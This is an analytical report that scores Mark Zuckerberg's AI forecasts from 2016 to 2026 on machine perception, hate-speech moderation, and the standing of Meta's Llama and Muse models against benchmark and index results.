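# Mark Zuckerberg's AI forecasts and how they turned out

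## What Zuckerberg has forecast and how to score it

Mark Zuckerberg co-founded Facebook in 2004 and still runs the company, which took the name Meta in 2021. Since 2016 he has told investors, senators, software developers and podcast audiences what artificial intelligence would be able to do, often saying how many years it would take. His expectations matter more than most executives' because his supervoting shares let him effectively determine who sits on Meta's board, as the newsletter Sources notes. What he expects of AI therefore shapes what the company spends on data centres, chips and researchers. When he published a letter on superintelligence in July 2025, analysts already expected the effort to increase Meta's capital spending, according to Sherwood News.

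Two Meta research groups and two model families come up repeatedly. FAIR, which began in 2013 as Facebook AI Research, works on long-term problems. Fortune (2020) credits RoBERTa, a language model, with opening the way to automatic moderation in languages such as Burmese, which have little digital text. Meta Superintelligence Labs, which Zuckerberg created in 2025, builds the company's newest models. The Llama models (2023 to 2025) had open weights, meaning anyone could download the trained parameters and run the models. Muse, which followed in April 2026, was closed at launch.

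A frontier model is one of the most capable models at the time of its release, and a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though there is no agreed test for it. Superintelligence means AI that clearly surpasses the best people across most intellectual tasks. Nolan (2025) defines it more strictly, as AI that surpasses human intelligence in all domains, so a forecast could come true under one definition years before the other. "Personal superintelligence" is Zuckerberg's phrase for superintelligence that each person has as an agent working toward their own goals.

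### The forecasts, 2016 to 2026

In this report, a forecast is a statement that something will happen, which events can prove right or wrong. A goal is a statement of what someone is trying to do, and it can fail only if it includes a date or a measure. A forecast's deadline window runs from the earliest to the latest date its wording implies, counted from the day Zuckerberg made it.

BigDATAwire's *AI to Surpass Human Perception in 5 to 10 Years, Zuckerberg Says* gives a full quotation from the April 2016 earnings call, and Fortune (2016) covered the developers' conference two weeks earlier. The last two entries come from *Personal Superintelligence* and *The Future is for Everyone*, letters Zuckerberg wrote for Meta's website.

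| Date | What he expected or wanted | Audience | Deadline window | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | More computing power alone will not produce AI that surpasses people | Facebook followers | None | Forecast, AI in general |
| April 2016 | To "build systems that are better than people in perception" | Developers | None | Goal, Facebook |
| April 2016 | Computers "better than people" at seeing, hearing and language | Investors | April 2021 to April 2026 | Forecast, AI in general |
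| April 2018 | AI tools that grasp the nuances of hate speech, over "a 5 to 10-year period" | Senators | April 2023 to April 2028 | Forecast, mainly Facebook |
| January 2024 | To "build general intelligence" and share it openly | Instagram followers | None | Goal, Meta |
| July 2024 | Llama models "the most advanced in the industry", starting the next year | Developers | January to December 2025 | Forecast, Meta |
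| January 2025 | AI that works as a "midlevel engineer", "probably in 2025" | Podcast listeners (Joe Rogan) | January to December 2025 | Forecast, Meta and its rivals |
| January 2025 | Llama 4 as "the leading state of the art model" | Facebook followers | January to December 2025 | Forecast, Meta |
| April 2025 | AI writes most of the code for Meta's Llama work in "12 to 18 months" | Podcast listeners (Dwarkesh Patel) | April to October 2026 | Forecast, Meta |
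| April 2025 | AI does "maybe half the development" within a year | Developers | By April 2026 | Forecast, Meta |
| July 2025 | Superintelligence "now in sight" | Readers of Meta's website | None | Forecast, AI in general |
| August 2026 | People able to use superintelligence "in the next few years" | Readers of Meta's website | From August 2026, no firm end | Forecast, AI in general |

### How to score them

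The same six steps apply to every row.

1. Find the words he used, in a transcript, a recording or a post, and set the headline aside.
2. Note the hedges, such as "probably" or "I would guess", and keep them attached to the forecast.
3. Work out the deadline window. Repeating a forecast later does not restart the clock.
4. Separate claims about AI in general from claims about Meta. A rival's model can make the first kind true and leave the second false.
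5. Choose a test that he could have accepted on the day he spoke.
6. Give a verdict.

Each forecast gets one of five verdicts. It is met if the predicted event happened by the deadline, late if it happened afterward, missed if the deadline has passed and it has not happened, and open if the deadline is still ahead. A statement with no date or no test is unscorable, and most goals fall into this category.

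Scorecards of this sort often count a goal as a forecast. AGIRecord, an anonymous website that tracks AI predictions, lists a prediction that Zuckerberg supposedly made in 2016 for 2026 and marks it as incorrect. But the sentence it quotes begins "One of our goals", and Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg wants Facebook to become better than you at hearing* (November 2015) reported that he said it to Fast Company that year. The sentence also includes "general cognition", which he left out of the forecast he made in April 2016. Facebook probably missed the goal, but a goal shows what the company wanted to achieve and is weak evidence of what Zuckerberg thought likely.

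Another error is to change the test once the result is known. A defender can pick a narrow benchmark that machines have already passed, and a critic can pick one built from machine failures. The company's own figures also need outside confirmation. At the April 2016 conference, Zuckerberg said a Facebook photo app used the best facial recognition system in the world, but Fortune remarked that Google and Microsoft would likely disagree.

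### A worked example: the 2016 forecast on the senses

On Facebook's first-quarter earnings call on 27 April 2016, Zuckerberg told analysts that the company was working on computer services with better perception than people, and he named seeing, hearing and language. He said he thought it was possible that within five to ten years computers would be "better than people at each of those things". He added, "That doesn't mean that the computers will be thinking or be generally better."

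The press coverage shows why the first step matters. Williams's *Zuckerberg sees 'better than human' AI in next 10 years* quotes the caveat but leaves it out of the headline. Computing's *Facebook's Zuckerberg believes AI will 'become better than humans at core senses'* changes Zuckerberg's "possible" to "will be better" in its opening and omits the caveat.

His hedge makes the forecast hard to score, because a claim that something is possible can't be proved wrong by its not happening. But people listening to an earnings call would naturally take him to mean that it was reasonably likely. The score should therefore depend on whether the event happened, with a note that he did not promise it.

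Five to ten years from the call is April 2021 to April 2026. The claim was about computer systems in general, so any company's model counts. On the same call, he also expected Facebook's own systems to "deeply understand" users' photos, videos and links over the same period. That second claim cannot be scored, because outsiders do not see what runs behind the news feed and he did not say how to measure depth of understanding.

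Zuckerberg had set out the aim two weeks earlier, at the developers' conference. Fortune explained it as systems that recognise and explain objects in an image, or understand speech. That suggests testing the forecast by comparing the best available system with ordinary adults on everyday seeing, listening and reading. If sorting photographs were enough, he was predicting something that had already happened. Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft had reported in 2015 that their program sorted the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, with slightly fewer errors than a trained person.

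The aim for hearing, which covered understanding speech, was met within the window. Patman and Chodroff (2024), in *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines*, played noisy recordings to native speakers of British English and to several speech recognition programs. The largest version of OpenAI's Whisper beat the listeners in every condition except pub noise, where it roughly tied with them. The study tested only one accent of one well-recorded language, and hearing involves more than transcription.

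The result for language is nearly as clear. SimpleBench reports that models outscore non-specialists on the vast majority of text benchmarks. Its own set of over 200 multiple-choice questions was designed as an exception, with puzzles about space and time, social situations and trick wording. Nine people averaged 83.7%. Claude Fable, a model from Anthropic, reached 81.9%, and the SimpleBench team has since struck out its statement that people outperform every model. Anthropic launched the first Fable model in June 2026, so people probably still led on these questions when the forecast period ended. But trick questions test reasoning at least as much as the perception of language, and Zuckerberg's caveat excluded reasoning, so on a fair reading the forecast was met for language.

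The forecast fails on vision. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary problems in text and images. One problem is to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right on every repeated try and every close variant of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with it than with text.

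Other tests from the same year as the 97% result show much wider gaps between models and people. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,876 visual questions, each of which three people had independently answered correctly. Eight models got three tries at each question, and one correct answer counted as a pass. The best model, GPT-6-Astra, passed 65.6% of all the questions and 27.5% of the counting questions. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) has 85 questions, including some that involve counting faces and separate regions. Three people averaged 96.1% on it, while the best of six models, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%.

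Some of this evidence can't show how often models fail at visual tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only problems that at least one model in a trial panel got wrong, and Su and colleagues removed questions that models had already mastered. Models may also read blurred print or identify rare birds better than most people can, and no one has compared models and people on a representative sample of everyday visual tasks. So if "better than people" means a higher average across all visual tasks, the question is not quite settled.

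Still, the selection cannot explain away the failures. Counting things in a picture is an ordinary use of sight, and it is hard to say a system sees better than people when almost anyone can beat it at that. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failed attempts by 24 models at intuitive visual problems. It attributed 53% to perception, meaning mistakes about visible things such as scale or the direction someone faces, and only 5% to abstract reasoning. Most of the rest involved inferring what the image didn't show.

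These tests came out after April 2026, which favours Zuckerberg because the models had extra months to improve. If they still do worse than people at such simple tasks in November, they had not overtaken people in April, so the vision part of the forecast is missed. The other two parts are met, but he said "each of those things", so the forecast as a whole is missed.

### What he thought would be harder

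In 2016 Zuckerberg spent about 100 hours building Jarvis, a home assistant that ran his lights and music and recognised visitors at the door. *Building Jarvis* (Zuckerberg, 2016), an essay published that December, describes the results. Silicon Republic reported that he again expected AI to be more accurate than people for each of the senses, in less than a decade. A decade counted from the essay would still have two weeks to run in early December 2026, but the forecast restates the one he made in April, so the April deadline applies.

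Zuckerberg found AI's perception encouraging but saw learning as the obstacle, writing that nobody knew how to make a system apply what it had learned in one field to an unrelated one. SiliconANGLE's *Mark Zuckerberg's Jarvis AI comes a long way* (2016) quotes him doubting that even 1,000 more hours would give him a system able to learn new skills by itself, short of a fundamental breakthrough. He therefore remarked, in Silicon Republic's report, that "AI is both closer and farther off than we imagine."

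He was right about that, although he seems to have had the order reversed. He expected visual perception to come first, but it has lagged. Kelly and colleagues describe models that achieve breakthroughs in mathematics and science but can still fail elementary tasks, most often visual ones. A single model now works across law, programming and chemistry, which is much closer to what he thought remote in 2016 than anything he could have built at home.

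In the January 2016 post, Zuckerberg rejected some people's view that AI would surpass human intelligence simply because computing kept getting cheaper, as Moore's law (the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) implied (*Mark Zuckerberg's Words on AI*, 2016). He argued that no amount of machine power could produce an AI able to do everything a person can until researchers understood how general learning works. His best guess at the missing piece was unsupervised learning, in which a system learns from the world without a person labelling the examples. CNNMoney covered the post on 27 January in *Mark Zuckerberg says there's nothing to fear from artificial intelligence* (2016). Hertling (2016) objected within the month that Zuckerberg had misrepresented the relevance of Moore's law to AI.

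Each of them was partly right. Language models first learn by predicting the next word in huge amounts of unlabelled text, a method closely related to the one Zuckerberg favoured. They also improved largely because companies trained them with far more computing power, and this happened without an agreed theory of general learning. But Zuckerberg's claim cannot be scored, because it has no date and holds only "until we solve this problem", with no test for when that has happened.

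## The 2018 forecast that AI would learn to recognise hate speech

Zuckerberg made his next dated forecast on 10 April 2018, while testifying before two Senate committees. The hearing was mainly about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had improperly obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Senator John Thune asked how Facebook distinguished hate speech from legitimate political argument, especially when it relied on AI to find the posts.

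According to the U.S. Congress record of the hearing, Zuckerberg called hate speech one of the hardest problems for AI, because a system has to know what a slur is and whether a remark is hateful, and most Facebook users don't write in English. But he was "optimistic that over a 5- to 10-year period" the company would have AI tools able to "get into some of the nuances" and be "more accurate in flagging things for our system". For now, he said, "we are just not there on that."

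Zuckerberg made the modest forecast that AI tools would grasp some nuances and flag posts more accurately than they did in 2018. He had just explained that Facebook's staff reviewed flagged posts and decided whether to remove them, so he was not promising that AI would decide alone.

Reporters stated the forecast more strongly than Zuckerberg had. Business Insider wrote that AI would not be ready to "reliably distinguish hate speech from legitimate expression" for another five to ten years, which implies that it would be reliable by then. Quartz wrote that AI would take "a primary role" in automatic detection, although it also printed his actual sentence. The Times of Israel reported in *Zuckerberg* that Facebook would have tools to stop hate speech before it spread.

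Within a week of the forecast, the legal scholar Evelyn Douek expressed scepticism in *Zuckerberg's New Hate Speech Plan* (2018). She pointed out that representatives of the large platforms had recently stressed the need for people to judge context. She also argued that defining hate speech always involves a value judgement, which better software cannot remove. That is a good reason to doubt that AI will ever settle what hate speech is. It matters less for scoring the forecast, because Zuckerberg was talking about flagging posts for Facebook's own system. A fair test is how well the tools apply the company's written rules, whether or not those rules are wise.

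The deadline window closes in April 2028, so the strong version still has 16 months to run.

### The two figures Facebook published

Facebook's regular enforcement reports contain two figures that look like a test of the forecast. The proactive rate is the share of removed hate speech that the company's systems found before any user reported it. Prevalence is the share of content views that are of hate speech, which Facebook estimates by having reviewers label a sample of views.

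| Period | Proactive rate for hate speech | Prevalence of hate speech on Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2017 | 24% | No estimate yet |
| July to September 2018 | 52% | No estimate yet |
| July to September 2019 | About 80% | No estimate yet |
| July to September 2020 | About 95% | 0.10% to 0.11% |
| April to June 2021 | Over 97% | 0.05% |

Facebook (2018) gave the first two proactive rates on a call with reporters, and Zuckerberg announced the third on another press call (Facebook, *Nov 13 Press Call Transcript*, 2019). Prevalence kept falling, to 0.03% in the third quarter of 2021 (Meta, *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Third Quarter 2021*, 2021).

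The proactive rate is the share of removed hate speech that AI found, so it leaves out every hateful post that Facebook didn't remove. Its rise from a quarter to nearly 100% therefore doesn't show that AI learned to find nearly all the hate speech on Facebook. Suppose 1,000 hateful posts appear and Facebook removes 50 of them, of which AI found 48. The proactive rate is 48 out of 50, or 96%, but 950 posts, or 95% of the total, are still up. If users stopped reporting posts altogether, the rate would rise to 100% without any improvement in the AI.

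Prevalence includes the hate speech that Facebook missed. At 0.05%, a person who looked at 200 posts a day would come across hate speech about once every ten days on average, though people in hostile groups or under attack would see far more. Prevalence is a reasonable measure of what users are exposed to but a poor measure of AI, because it also falls when Facebook shows borderline posts to fewer people, when users spend more time on harmless videos, or when the company narrows its definition of hate speech.

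Both figures also depend on how the company counts. Before late 2023, when a user reported a post, Meta treated the comments beneath it as reported too. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* explains that the company then stopped doing this, which raised the proactive rate for several kinds of violation without any change in the AI. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes an apparent rise in the prevalence of nudity on Instagram to better training for the reviewers who label the sample. Meta has since begun using AI to help measure prevalence. If that AI misses the same violating posts as the AI that moderates the site, the figures will not include them.

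Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) contains the most recent data, which run to June 2026. Prevalence held steady in most areas. Meta names only nudity and graphic violence as exceptions, so the prevalence of hate speech (which Meta now calls hateful conduct) presumably changed little.

### A firmer promise, due by the end of 2019

Seven months after the hearing, Zuckerberg made a bolder forecast with a much earlier deadline. In *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement*, an essay he posted on 15 November 2018, he wrote that by the end of 2019 Facebook expected to have trained its systems to "proactively detect the vast majority of problematic content". The Dutch Ministry of Health (2020) later released the essay among its emails with Facebook.

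Zuckerberg did not single out hate speech, but his essay discusses it at length, and Stanley, reporting for the Daily Dot, understood his promise to include it. Zuckerberg also said progress on hate speech would require advances in technology and more language experts. Facebook had been slow to act against incitement in Myanmar, but the essay reports that the company's systems found 63% of the hate speech it removed there in the third quarter of 2018, up from 13% in late 2017. The increase is encouraging, but this figure is also a proactive rate and has the same flaw.

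If "the vast majority" refers to the proactive rate, Zuckerberg came close. That rate was about 80% for hate speech in November 2019, and a year earlier it was already 96% for nudity and 99% for terrorist content. But he wrote of the majority of problematic content, and most readers would take that to include posts Facebook had not removed, which the proactive rate leaves out.

Frances Haugen, a former product manager, copied thousands of pages of internal documents before she left Facebook in 2021, and The Wall Street Journal reported on them that autumn. The documents showed that in 2019 a senior engineer had estimated that Facebook's automated systems removed posts accounting for only 2% of the views of hate speech on the platform. In March 2021 another team put the share at 3% to 5%. At about that time, the company was reporting a proactive rate of over 97%. The internal estimates concern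 views, while the example above counts posts, but both show a large gap between the proactive rate and the share of hate speech removed automatically.

Facebook replied in October 2021 that critics were using the wrong measure. It conceded that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing", and said this was why it had always treated prevalence as the most important metric (Facebook, 2021). It added that removal was only part of its work and that it also reduced the distribution of posts it did not take down.

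The second point has some merit. A system may suspect that a post is hateful and push it down the feed without being confident enough to delete it, so the share removed understates the share detected. But the gap between the two would have to be enormous for the 2019 promise to have come true. Low prevalence doesn't show that the AI succeeded either, since hate speech can be a tiny part of what people see even if the systems miss most of it. Facebook's *Community standards report* (2019) described the company's moderation problems as "far from solved" seven weeks before the deadline. Facebook missed the promise for hate speech, but the promise can't be scored for all problematic content taken together because the company published no estimate of the total.

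### Why the 2025 rule change alters the test

On 7 January 2025 Zuckerberg announced in a video that Meta would loosen its rules and rely less on automated filters. He said the filters mistakenly took down a lot of content. Meta would now use them for illegal content and severe violations, and would generally wait for a user report before acting on lesser ones. He admitted that Meta would "catch less bad stuff" as a result.

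Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) reported that Facebook acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in the first quarter of 2025, the lowest figure since 2018. Facebook's new rules also permitted some posts about immigrants and LGBTQ people that the old ones had banned. Social Media Today reported a 7% drop in proactive detection of hateful conduct. Meta stressed its gains in accuracy, saying that its mistakes in the United States fell by half in one quarter. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reported a reduction of more than 75% by August.

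None of this shows whether the AI got better or worse. A company that looks for less hate speech will find less, and if it narrows the definition, some posts will no longer count towards the prevalence figure even though they are still on the site. Mistakes can also fall without any technical progress. Suppose a system flags 100 posts and is right about 70 of them. If the company acts only on the 40 that the system is surest of, and 36 of those are hateful, the same system's accuracy rises from 70% to 90%, but it catches about half as many hateful posts.

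To measure the effect of the change, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, collected nearly 8 million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of the House of Representatives, half from each party, from the six months on either side of it. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports that abusive comments tripled, and that threats and hate speech each rose about fourfold. Meta responded, in The Star's *Watchdog* (2026), that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase during 2025.

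Both statements could be true. Comments to politicians are a small and unusually angry part of Facebook, and Meta counts violations of its new rules, which may not match the researchers' categories. The study can't prove that the rule change caused the rise, because a new president took office in the same month. But it shows why Meta's prevalence figure can no longer settle the argument. According to the digital rights group SMEX, the Oversight Board, the outside body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked in April 2025 for reporting that would remain "comparable over time" when the company changes its priorities.

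### Moderation by large language models

While Meta was cutting back its filters, it was also replacing its older moderation systems with large language models. The older systems were classifiers, programs trained to sort posts into categories, and they struggled with satire and changing slang, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Large language models can read a post together with the written rule and take the post's context into account. That should help with a problem Zuckerberg described in 2018, distinguishing people who use a slur to attack someone from people who quote it to condemn it.

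Meta first said in spring 2025 that language models were beginning to outperform people in "select policy areas", which it did not name. In March 2026 it announced systems that it said work in the languages of 98% of people online and adapt to regional code words, emoji and slang (Meta, 2026). Its earlier systems had covered about 80 languages. The abilities Meta described are very nearly those Zuckerberg forecast in 2018.

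The published test results, however, do not cover hate speech. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports that the systems stop 5,000 attempted password scams a day that no review team had caught, find twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers with over 60% fewer mistakes, and cut user reports of celebrity impersonation by 80%. Its example of a subtle case is a fake sporting goods shop. Meta's 2026 enforcement report likewise credits language models with reducing nudity on Facebook, a category that Zuckerberg considered easier than hate speech in 2018.

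*Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (heise online, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports the nearest thing to a general error rate. In Meta's internal tests, language models made 13% fewer errors than people and found 10% more violations. The models had taken over half of the requests that once went to human reviewers, and Meta planned to raise the share to 90% for some kinds of content by the end of 2026. Some employees complained that the models still blocked harmless posts and that Meta lacked adequate ways to measure their performance, which the company denied.

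In his 2018 essay, Zuckerberg wrote that reviewers got more than one in ten cases wrong, depending on the type of content. If they still got exactly one in ten wrong, a 13% improvement would mean that the models only reduce the errors from 10 to 8.7 in every hundred cases. Meta's latest figure for precision, the share of its enforcement actions that were correct, is about 91% on Facebook for all kinds of violation, so roughly one action in eleven is a mistake. Precision doesn't include violations that Meta never acted on.

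Independent research suggests that hate speech is harder to detect than these averages imply. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested publicly available detection models on a random, human-labelled sample of Twitter posts from a single day in 2022, covering eight languages. The models did far worse on these posts than on the usual academic test sets, and worst of all in non-European languages. They often mistook merely offensive remarks for hateful ones. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) gave seven systems, including leading language models, the same set of more than a million artificial English sentences. The systems disagreed widely about which were hateful, and they disagreed more about sentences targeting some groups than others.

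Neither study tested Meta's current systems, and the newest models are much stronger than those of 2024. But the Center for Countering Digital Hate used more recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1, to label its Facebook comments, and its manual checks found the labels about 79% accurate. The Oversight Board began its own research on moderation by language models only in October 2026, with *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). In a submission to that project, CyberWell (2026), which monitors online antisemitism, lists interpreting context among the persistent problems.

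### Verdicts on the modest and strong claims

Zuckerberg's forecast that AI would grasp "some" of the nuances of hateful language has come true, though almost any progress would have been enough to meet it. AI tools also flag posts more accurately than they did in 2018, when users still found about half of the hate speech that Facebook removed. The evidence for both improvements comes more from the general ability of language models than from anything Meta has published about hate speech.

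The reporters made the strong claim that AI would reliably tell hate speech from legitimate expression. It has until April 2028 to come true and has not done so yet. To show that it had, Meta would need to publish, for each major language, how much of the hate speech in a random sample of posts its systems catch and how often they flag innocent posts. People outside the company would need to check the labels.

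## The promises that Meta's models would lead

On 18 January 2024 Zuckerberg announced on Instagram that Meta's long-term vision was to "build general intelligence", open-source it "responsibly" and make it widely available. When The Verge asked what he meant by general intelligence, he replied that he had no "one-sentence, pithy definition" and that the important part was its breadth. Because he gave neither a deadline nor a test, the goal can't be scored as met or missed.

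Zuckerberg was more specific about hardware. He said that by the end of 2024 Meta would have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and computing power equivalent to almost 600,000 H100s when its other chips were included. The research firm Omdia estimated that Meta bought about 150,000 H100s in 2023 and 224,000 chips of the same generation in 2024. Meta therefore probably reached the first figure, with about 374,000 chips, although some may not have been running by December. Because Zuckerberg controlled the orders, this is weak evidence about his judgement of AI.

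### The claims with dates

Zuckerberg made his first dated claim about Meta's models in July 2024, in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, an open letter that accompanied Llama 3.1. He admitted that Llama 2 had been behind the best models of 2023 and described Llama 3 as competitive with those of 2024. He wrote that Meta expected future Llama models to become "the most advanced in the industry" starting in 2025.

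That was ambitious but not absurd. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days between the first time a publicly available closed model reached a given score and the release of each major open-weight model that matched it. By that measure, the largest Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind, and DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that alarmed investors in January 2025, was 130.

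Zuckerberg was more specific in a Facebook post on 24 January 2025. He wrote that he expected "Llama 4 to become the leading state of the art model" that year and Meta AI, the assistant inside the company's apps, to be "the leading assistant serving more than 1 billion people". A few days later he told investors that "our goal for Llama 4 is to lead", in remarks that the programmer Simon Willison copied to his blog. He was only stating an aim to investors, but he had already published a forecast on Facebook.

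### Llama 4 and the Chatbot Arena dispute

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025. It advertised Maverick's score on Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The score would have placed Maverick second on the site's leaderboard, but it came from an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release. When the Arena's operators tested the version that people could download, it ranked far lower. They said that Meta should have made the difference clearer.

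Zuckerberg gave his account at the end of the month in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Mark Zuckerberg*. Patel pointed out that Maverick ranked 35th on the Arena and that rival models of its class, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, seemed to beat it on many major benchmarks. Zuckerberg answered that a lot of benchmarks were "quite easily gameable". He said his team had found it "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick that could reach the top of the Arena, but the released model had not been tuned this way. He added that trying too hard to do well on such rankings had led Meta astray, and that the company's own benchmark was "basically user value in Meta AI".

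He was right that companies can game the Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants there in the run-up to Llama 4. Testing that many models and publishing only the best result raises a company's score through luck alone. But Meta had used the high Arena score in its own announcement, and the Arena's unreliability doesn't explain why Maverick also trailed on other tests.

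The appeal to user value is weaker. Patel objected that nobody could compare user value across companies, and Zuckerberg said only that Meta "might be able to" by running other models in its product. He had a reasonable point about speed, since someone chatting on a phone may well prefer a good answer in half a second to a better one in half a minute. That could make Maverick the right model for WhatsApp, but not "the leading state of the art model" he had forecast in January. A private measure he introduced after the results came in is not a fair test of that forecast.

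Former insiders have since been harsher. Yann LeCun, who founded FAIR and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks and that Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved. LeCun did not run the group that built Llama 4, and he had left to start a company with a different approach to AI, so he had some reason to be critical. But his account fits the Arena episode. It is also compatible with Meta's denial in April 2025 that it had trained its models on the test questions, because a company can choose a different variant for each test without training any of them on the questions.

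Behemoth, a much larger Llama 4 model with more than two trillion parameters, was still unreleased. Zuckerberg told Patel it would be "our first model that's sort of at the frontier". In May 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had delayed it because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. In July The New York Times reported that the company's new AI leaders had discussed abandoning it. Meta did not release it that year. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) gives a timeline of key open-weight models that includes Llama 3.1 but nothing from Meta in 2025.

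Zuckerberg's January 2025 forecast about Llama 4 was wrong. His July 2024 forecast was wrong too, since Llama 4 was the only new generation of Llama that Meta released in 2025. Even if Meta had released Behemoth and it had been "sort of at the frontier," as he hoped, it would not have been the leading model.

### Meta AI's billion users

The forecast about users turned out much better and, by Meta's own count, was met months early. Zuckerberg told Patel in April 2025 that almost a billion people used Meta AI each month, and in May he told shareholders that it had reached a billion. By October he was telling investors that it had more than a billion.

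It is weak evidence of the models' quality, though. Zuckerberg told Patel that people used Meta AI mostly inside WhatsApp, an app they already had. A company that puts an assistant in front of over three billion people can reach a billion users even if the assistant is mediocre.

Zuckerberg did not say what Meta AI should lead in, so whether it became "the leading assistant" can't be scored. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT in October 2025. Someone who tries an assistant once a month counts towards a monthly total but usually not a weekly one, so ChatGPT's users were probably more active.

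### The rebuilding under Alexandr Wang

Zuckerberg responded to Llama 4 by starting again. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Wang became Meta's chief AI officer and head of the new Meta Superintelligence Labs, which brought the company's AI teams together. In *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), Zuckerberg described approving a further commitment of "like $100 billion, $200 billion" at the end of 2025, before he had seen the new models. He remembered asking Wang, "are you sure this is going to work?"

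The first result was Muse Spark, in April 2026. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*, the model scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, behind Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Llama 4 Maverick had scored 18. Meta said its new training methods could match Maverick's performance with less than a tenth of the computing power.

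Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, builds the index by combining its results from a set of tests into one number. In the current version, knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each make up a quarter of the score. The company replaces tests as models master them, so the same score can mean different things in different months. In the table, April's score comes from The Decoder, early September's from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026), and mid-October's from Chen (2026), in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*. The November scores come from Artificial Analysis.

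| Date in 2026 | Version of the index | Meta's models | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 4.0 or 4.1 | Muse Spark 52 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all higher |
| 2 September | 4.1 | Muse Spark 1.3 62 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 higher |
| 13 October | 4.2 or 4.3 | Muse Wonder 52, Muse Wonder Full 56 | Claude Opus 5.5 58, GPT-6 Astra 53 |
| 9 November | 5 | Muse Wonder 44 | Claude Opus 5.5 58, GPT-6 Astra 57 |
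| 17 November | 5 | Muse Wonder 44 | GPT-6.2 Astra 62, Gemini 4 Carbon 60, Claude Opus 5.5 59 |

The test became harder during the period the table covers, so Meta's two scores of 52, six months apart, do not mean that its heavy spending brought no improvement. On 4 September Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped a science test that the best models had mastered, added two difficult tests of office work, and doubled the weight of test material that it keeps private. Muse Wonder is a much larger model than Muse Spark 1.3, yet it scored ten points lower six weeks later.

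Meta's position relative to its rivals is a better guide, and it improved for a while. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) had Meta within ten points of first place. On 2 September, only two Claude models scored higher than Muse Spark 1.3, although the version with that score was in limited preview for Meta's partners. Two days later, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Meta ranked third among the labs. In October, Muse Wonder Full scored three points higher than GPT-6 Astra and came within two points of Claude Opus 5.5. That is the closest Meta has come to the lead Zuckerberg forecast for 2025.

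Muse Wonder lost ground on 27 October, when Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of the index, which includes new tests of coding and scientific research and gives 60% of its weight to tests with private questions or answers. GPT-6 Astra rose from 53 to 57, and Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58. Muse Wonder fell to 44 (Artificial Analysis, *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36*, 2026), so its gap to GPT-6 Astra widened from one point to 13. Muse Wonder Full led one of the nine tests, on answering questions about long professional documents. But Anthropic and OpenAI held the first five places overall and Google the sixth, with 50 points, so Muse Wonder Full scored at most 50.

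The drop shows how much Meta's near-lead in October depended on the choice of tests. It doesn't prove that Meta had tuned its models to the old tests, since the new ones may contain more of the work that Muse Wonder does badly.

The November releases left Meta further behind. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon third. Meta is therefore fourth among the labs at best. Its small models do better on price. Muse Ember, released in November, was the cheapest model to score at least 36 on the index.

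Muse Wonder has no such advantage. LeMagIT's *Muse Wonder et Wonder Full* (2026) judged the two models competitive but held back by pricing and weak support for business customers. The later figures support the complaint about price. Muse Wonder cost $6.95 per task in the index, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 11 points higher at $1.27 per task.

The October 2026 results statement from Meta (2026) also bears on the forecasts for 2025, because in it Zuckerberg called Muse Wonder "our first frontier model". If that is true, no Llama model was ever among the most capable of its time, let alone the leader. The phrase deserves some caution, because he was promoting a new product and in July 2024 had called the largest Llama 3.1 "the first frontier-level open source AI model". Still, an executive has little reason to belittle his earlier models unless they were already obviously weaker.

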